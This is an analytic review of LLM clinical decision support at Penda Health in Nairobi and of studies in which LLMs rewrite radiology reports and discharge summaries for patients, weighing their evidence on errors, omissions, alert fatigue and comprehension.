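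Penda also tried to change clinicians' habits. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so even a fast alert came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit and chose a colleague in each clinic to show others how to use the tool. It also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the researchers could not determine whether the clinician saw them. The tool did not yet display red alerts reliably or record whether clinicians acknowledged them.

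The table compares the reduction in errors before and after the most active coaching began.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues call the later effect "significantly greater", but a rough calculation from their published intervals suggests the increases for diagnosis and treatment could each be due to chance. The fall in the left-in-red rate is more convincing because it is large and covers all visits rather than a sample. However, clinicians knew Penda was measuring this rate, and some may have learned to add whatever words would clear the alert.

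The study also can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the coaching, because no group received coaching without alerts. Some of the benefit may have come from closer supervision, which could help without any AI. Penda could test this by having coaches discuss the hidden alerts with clinicians in the comparison group after each shift.

Clinicians who used the tool also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. But the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end, so the coaching and rankings apparently did not help everyone.

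OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits the results to the model, the design and the rollout together, and states that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Penda's safety reports include a case in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable medicine to a patient in early pregnancy and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. Coaching clinicians to follow alerts can't help when the model doesn't produce the right alert.

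### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them, is a familiar problem with older decision support. These systems follow fixed rules, such as showing a warning whenever a prescription contains two particular drugs. A fixed rule can trigger a warning even when the notes contain a reason it does not apply. An LLM can read the notes, so in principle it should raise fewer pointless alerts.

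Older systems can still work well within a narrow area. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced rule-based reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although other quality improvements at the same time may explain part of the rise. Many other conditions had no reminders.

A tool that covers every condition has many more opportunities to interrupt. AI Consult produced 155,450 responses in 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. Most were probably green or yellow, but 35% to 45% of visits had at least one step that was red on the first check. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day would get red pop-ups with seven to nine of them, which is a lot for a signal reserved for serious problems.

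Penda had to adjust the thresholds to prevent even more interruptions. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule. Missing vital signs still triggered red alerts. A software fault also caused chains of pop-ups. If a clinician closed a red alert while typing the next note, the software checked the unfinished note and often raised another alert. Clinicians were also distracted when no alert appeared, because they waited to see whether one was coming. Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished.

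The colours are only a rough guide to whether there is an error. The table shows how often raters found one when a step's last check was red, yellow or green.

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The raters judged that a third of treatments with a green tick contained an error. A tired clinician who takes the tick as approval could become less careful, and "not checked further" might be a more accurate label. The raters also judged that more than half of the diagnoses left in red had no error, so clinicians may sometimes have been right to leave an alert unresolved. For tests, the colours had no clear relationship with errors.

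Yellow alerts can affect care even though they don't force an interruption. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. His clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Penda's first automatic design had only red pop-ups, so it might have missed this case.

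Dealing with alerts takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a difference that would add more than an hour over 20 patients. All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care, but 21 others did not respond. Some respondents complained that the advice kept changing. One got red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting everything.

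### The randomized trial

Four days after the first study ended, a trial designed to measure patient outcomes began in Penda's 16 clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 103 clinical officers used the EHR with or without an almost identical version of AI Consult. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

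Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports a "23% decrease" in treatment failures without mentioning that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; one clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. But the apparent benefit depends on a statistical model and could still be due to chance.

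Serious failures are rare in primary care, so even a useful tool may have little measurable effect on them. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The model costs four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile, but the trial doesn't establish that there is one.

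The records did improve again. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Most of the more specific measures, including correct antibiotic use and diagnosis of high blood pressure, showed no difference. Clinicians with the tool were slightly less likely to identify patients at risk of type 2 diabetes.

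The second study was more independent than the first, with no authors from OpenAI and funding from the Gates Foundation, but it was not a fully independent replication, because three of its authors also worked on the first study and the clinics were the same. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult a few weeks earlier and kept habits from it, which would make the tool look less effective than it is. Neither study can show whether AI Consult would work in a network with slower software or less experience of coaching.

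The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the first study did not reappear. Clinicians may have become faster at handling alerts, or may have done less in response.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 289 of these, the clinician had partly followed the advice, because clinicians followed it fully or not at all in only 427 cases.

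Partial responses may be common because one alert can recommend several actions. The alert about the child's anaemia contained four recommendations, and the final record shows only that the clinician added diagnoses. Penda could test alerts that show the most important action first and count how often clinicians complete it.

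## Medical reports rewritten for patients

A patient who reads a model's rewrite of her medical report usually can't tell whether it is right, unlike the clinicians in Nairobi, who could judge the model's text. But the original may be of little use to her either, because radiologists write for other doctors. More patients now see these reports anyway, as Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*. US law requires immediate release of medical records to patients, and British patients can read theirs in the NHS App.

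### CT reports for cancer patients

*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), by Prucker and colleagues in Munich, tested rewrites on 200 adults with cancer who were having routine follow-up CT scans. In April and May 2025, the team assigned patients alternately to a standard report or to a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A radiologist had to review every simplified report.

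Patients took a median of 2 minutes to read the simplified reports and 7 minutes to read the standard ones. On nine questions with a seven-point scale, they also rated the simplified reports as much easier to understand, less demanding and more useful.

Nobody tested whether patients had understood their reports correctly. A report that leaves out a new tumour can still be easy to read, and the patient would have no reason to rate it lower. The trial was also open-label, so patients who knew they had the simplified version may have rated it generously. With alternate assignment, staff can often predict which version the next patient will get, which could influence whom they enrol. Neither the open-label design nor the alternate assignment is likely to explain a drop from 7 minutes to 2.

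The radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They rated errors as severe in 4% of reports and omissions as severe in 4%. Between four and eight of the 100 reports therefore had a severe error or omission, depending on how many had both.

Alabed and colleagues reviewed 38 earlier studies and found a lower rate of clinically significant errors, 0.9%. That figure comes from only two studies, which may have defined a serious error differently. Because the Munich trial covered 100 reports, its true rate of severe factual errors could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

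A radiologist's review before release would catch some of these errors, but Alabed and colleagues doubt that most radiology departments have time for it. When a patient pastes her report into a chatbot at home, no radiologist checks the output, and none of the 38 studies tested this use. The Munich team warns against this use, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025).

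### How a readability formula works

Studies of simplified text often report a Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

In the Munich trial, the average grade fell from 13.7 to 8.9. (The formula was designed for English, so these grades mean less if the reports were in German, as they probably were.)

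The table compares an invented instruction for a patient on apixaban, a blood thinner, with two rewrites. The original is one sentence of 20 words and 38 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.9 − 15.59 = 14.6.

| Version | Text | Words, sentences, syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Take one apixaban tablet twice daily, and seek emergency care immediately if you experience prolonged bleeding or injure your head. | 20, 1, 38 | 14.6 |
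| Complete rewrite | Take one apixaban tablet twice a day. Go to an emergency department straight away if you bleed for a long time or hit your head. | 25, 2, 35 | 5.8 |
| Shorter rewrite | Take your blood thinner each day. Get help if you bleed a lot. | 13, 2, 14 | −0.3 |

The shorter rewrite has the best reading-level score, by six grades, but it omits the dose, the warning about head injuries and the instruction to go to an emergency department. A patient who followed it might take only half her prescribed dose. If she fell and hit her head, she might stay at home because she saw no blood, although she could be bleeding inside her skull.

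The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so the same words in a random order would get the same grade. Replacing the comma in the original with a full stop lowers the grade from 14.6 to 10.7, even though the words stay the same. The drug's name raises the grade because it has four syllables, but the patient needs the name to find the right box.

Simplifying a report can also remove its uncertainty. The 2026 randomized study *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed diagnostic uncertainty among the risks. For example, a radiologist may write that a spot on the liver is "probably benign" and recommend another scan in three months. "You have a harmless spot on your liver" is simpler, but it gives the patient no reason to come back for the scan.

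### What GPT-4 left out of discharge summaries

*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this trade-off between simplicity and completeness. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York, aiming for one page at a sixth-grade reading level. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the average reading level fell from grade 11.0 to 6.2.

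Two resident physicians checked each rewrite against the original. In 18 of the 100 reviews, they saw a possible safety risk. In 46, they found an inaccuracy. The main problem was an omission in 24 of those reviews and a hallucination in only four. One rewrite left out two scan findings and the nausea and vomiting that were among the patient's reasons for coming to hospital. Another included the statement that the hospital "gave water pills for heart problems". The patient could have concluded that her heart had begun to fail, when she was only restarting her usual medicines.

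Zaretsky and colleagues think many omissions came from their prompt, which they had refined for readability. They worry less about omissions than about hallucinations, because patients also receive the original summary. I don't find this very reassuring, because a patient who needs the rewrite probably couldn't spot the missing scan finding in 1,520 words of medical prose, and the rewrite doesn't include a reminder to check the original.

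GPT-3.5, an older model, had a similar rate of problems. In *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, the discharge instructions it wrote had potentially harmful faults in 18 of 100 cases, and three of the 100 introduced a new medicine.

No patients took part in the 2024 study. NYU Langone has since completed a randomized trial in which 61 people received either GPT-4's discharge instructions or the standard ones, according to its registration, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*. The trial's results should better show whether such rewrites help patients.

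### From an easier text to the right action

A rewritten report can succeed or fail at several points before it changes what a patient does. Readability is a property of the text. Comprehension means that the patient can explain the text correctly, and recall means that she can still do so later without it. Correct action means that she follows the instructions correctly, for example by taking a tablet at the right time or going to hospital after a fall.

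In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) report that readers understood a rewritten discharge letter better than the original, even though it scored slightly worse for readability. In 2023 they gave 341 Italian adults, recruited online, either an invented discharge letter or GPT-4's rewrite of it. The median reader answered two of five questions correctly with the original and four with the rewrite. On an Italian readability index, where a higher score means an easier text, the original scored 49.9 and the rewrite 48.6.

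GPT-4's clearer organization and explanations probably explain the difference, since the index can't measure either. But readers of the rewrite were not significantly better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment, either in this experiment or in a second one with 791 medical and nursing students. Patients who don't find the date may miss the appointment, which can matter more than whether they answer several questions about the diagnosis correctly.

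In a US study, *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested comprehension, giving each participant two original discharge summaries and two rewritten ones. Participants scored 1.2 points higher on four multiple-choice questions with the rewrites, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*.

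Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, tested understanding with open questions. Multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses and remind the reader what to look for. The 48 participants, actors trained to play patients, each read the original letter and GPT-4's version in random order for one of three cases of high blood pressure, diabetes or diabetic kidney disease. Physicians had chosen 24 points per case that a patient needs to know to stay safe, and counted how many the actors explained in their own words.

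The actors missed 24.3% of the points with GPT-4's letters and 34.8% with the originals. They improved most on medicines, where the share of points they fully explained rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. The original letters listed medicines in a condensed table, while GPT-4 wrote out what each one was for. The actors improved much less on advice about preventing complications, and still missed 37% of those points with GPT-4's letters. Many of those points required connecting a symptom with an action, such as recognizing that trembling can mean low blood sugar and then eating something sugary.

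This comparison favours GPT-4, because the main analysis left out five of the 72 points. GPT-4's letters didn't include those five, so their readers couldn't have learned them. If the five count as missed, and readers of the originals missed them about as often as the rest, the miss rates become roughly 30% for GPT-4's letters and 35% for the originals, which halves GPT-4's advantage. Holderried and colleagues report that the overall pattern was the same when they included all 72 points. Their earlier paper, *What's Going On With Me*, counted 11 of the 72 as missing from GPT-4's letters.

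The best evidence from real inpatients comes from Rust, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation*. They randomly assigned 128 patients at a German hospital to receive either a standard discharge summary or one rewritten by GPT-4o and reviewed by the treating physician. At discharge, patients who received the rewritten version scored 9.6 points higher on a 100-point questionnaire about their knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after their own health.

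Greater confidence may help a patient follow a complicated plan. It could also harm her if the summary omits a warning and she feels sure enough not to call anyone. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases because it records only what patients believe about their abilities.

The table lists what each study measured.

| Study | Readers | Were they patients at the time? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
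| Zaretsky and colleagues | Physicians | No | Readability, accuracy |
| Prucker and colleagues | 200 adults with cancer | Yes, at routine scans | Readability, reading time, self-rated comprehension |
| Kumar and colleagues | 553 adults | Read sample summaries, not their own | Tested comprehension |
| Bert and colleagues | 341 adults, 791 students | No | Readability, tested comprehension |
| Holderried and colleagues | 48 actors | No | Tested comprehension, with the letter in view |
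| Rust and colleagues | 128 inpatients | Yes, at discharge | Self-rated knowledge, skills and confidence |

The two studies with real patients relied on self-ratings. The three that tested comprehension either recruited people who were not patients or had participants read someone else's records. None of the results in the table shows what patients remembered a week later or whether they took their medicines correctly.

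### Low health literacy

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. Estimates of how many people lack it depend heavily on the threshold. Hua and colleagues report that 36% of adults in the US assessment mentioned earlier were at the basic level or below. A talk summary on the Rethinking Clinical Trials website says that nine in ten adults have limited health literacy, a figure that probably includes everyone below the highest level. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* gives a figure of 59% for Germany.

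According to the talk summary, people with low health literacy are readmitted to hospital more often, take their medicines less reliably and die earlier. Poverty and poor health may explain part of this, so clearer letters alone would probably not eliminate these differences.

Rewrites seem to help these readers most. The median score rose from 1 to 3.5 out of 5 among the Italian adults without a background in health care, and from 3 to 4 among those with one. In the US study, the gains were larger for people who reported less health knowledge, and for Black and Hispanic participants.

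But the people who most need simpler text are also the hardest to keep in a study. Only 553 of the 1,039 adults who enrolled in the US study finished it. Those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and less likely to have a bachelor's degree. If some of them left because even the rewritten summaries were too hard, the average gain is larger than people like them would get. Nearly two thirds of the German actors whose education was recorded had a university degree.

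Some patients need a translation more than a simpler text. Most US emergency patients who prefer a language other than English receive their instructions in English, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a feasibility study of LLM translation. A mistranslated dose is especially hard to catch because the doctor who signs the instructions may not read Spanish and the patient may not read English.

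### Fear and forgetting

Patients often receive medical information when they are least able to absorb it. A patient who has just read the word "metastasis" may still be thinking about it when she reaches the paragraph about her tablets. Holderried and colleagues cite research in which people quickly forgot their discharge instructions unless someone reinforced them, and other work suggesting that stress and uncertainty make information harder to process.

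This is good reason to expect anxious patients to remember less, but it doesn't show whether rewriting reduces the loss. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand and recall less of either letter than the actors did, but still to do better with the rewrite. I am less sure how large the benefit would be. Stress could make it larger, because anxious patients have less attention left for working out jargon, or smaller, because a frightened reader may stop at the first alarming sentence in either version.

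The cancer patients in Munich had reason to be afraid, but the trial's main measures did not include anxiety, and a routine scan is different from a first diagnosis. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* comes closer to studying patients under pressure. It compared discharge texts by GPT and by clinicians in emergency eye care, where patients are often acutely anxious and have trouble with their sight. As its title indicates, it concerns what patients preferred, and patients who prefer a text may still forget its instructions, such as how often to use their eye drops.

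A hospital could measure directly whether rewritten reports help anxious patients as much as calm ones. It would record patients' anxiety when they receive either the original or the rewritten report, then phone them two days later to ask what they are taking and what would make them seek help. Comparing their answers with their medical records would show what they remembered and, to some extent, whether they acted on it.

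Simplified reports may also frighten patients sooner. Alabed and colleagues warn that a woman could read about the death of her fetus before any clinician has spoken to her. A plain rewrite would remove the delay that jargon sometimes causes. But patients tend to want their results before an appointment, so withholding them isn't an obvious solution. A hospital could let each patient decide in advance whether to open results alone or with a clinician.

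### Writing for a frightened reader

Four common recommendations follow from these limits on memory: put the urgent action first, make few points, use plain numbers, and ask patients to repeat the instructions in their own words. There is little evidence for using them with AI-written text, and none of the studies above tested any of them on patients known to be distressed.

Putting the urgent action first is probably the easiest change to adopt. For the patient on apixaban, the letter would open with the instruction to go to an emergency department after a head injury, and explain the diagnosis later. None of the comprehension studies varied the order of the text, so it is unclear how much this would help. A simple first test, suggested by the Italian results, would be to move the follow-up date to the top of the letter and count how many more readers find it.

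Models often simplify text by adding definitions and explanations, which conflicts with making fewer points and can make the text longer. In *Enhancing Physician-Patient Communication in Oncology Using GPT-4 Through Simplified Radiology Reports*, the average report grew from 819 words to 1,026. A word limit prevents this, but the model must then choose what to leave out, which went badly at NYU.

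*Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* compared short summaries with full-length simplified reports for lung and bowel cancer. Radiologists rated the summaries higher for lung scans, even for completeness, but the pattern differed for bowel cancer. The ratings did not measure what patients understood.

The German letters each contained 24 important points, about six times what working memory can hold, so a patient can't remember them all after one reading, however simple the sentences are. It may be better to put the three or four most urgent points on the first page and write the rest as reference material. A clinician should choose the urgent points, because a model that ranks them wrongly would put the most important warning on page two.

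Plain numbers matter most for doses. About half of patients who take many medicines misread at least one dosage instruction, according to research that Holderried and colleagues cite. "One tablet at 8 in the morning and one at 8 in the evening" is harder to misread than "twice daily". Their actors did better on medicines with GPT-4's letters, but the letters differed in many ways, so the result doesn't show whether the way the numbers were written made the difference. Software could copy drug names and doses directly from the prescription and let the model write only the explanation. The model then couldn't invent a dose, but it could still misdescribe what the drug is for.

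Patients also want to see the original report next to the simplified version, according to the studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed. A relative with medical knowledge or the next doctor could then check the rewrite, but the original would be little help to a patient who can't understand it.

Research on ordinary discharge education supports teach-back, in which patients repeat the instructions in their own words. Holderried and colleagues recommend testing it together with AI-written letters but did not do so. Their open questions worked similarly and exposed gaps that a satisfaction survey would have missed. The main obstacle is staff time, so a nurse might ask only about the most dangerous misunderstanding, such as what the patient on apixaban would do if she fell and hit her head. If the patient says she would wait to see whether it bled, the nurse can correct her before she goes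 home.
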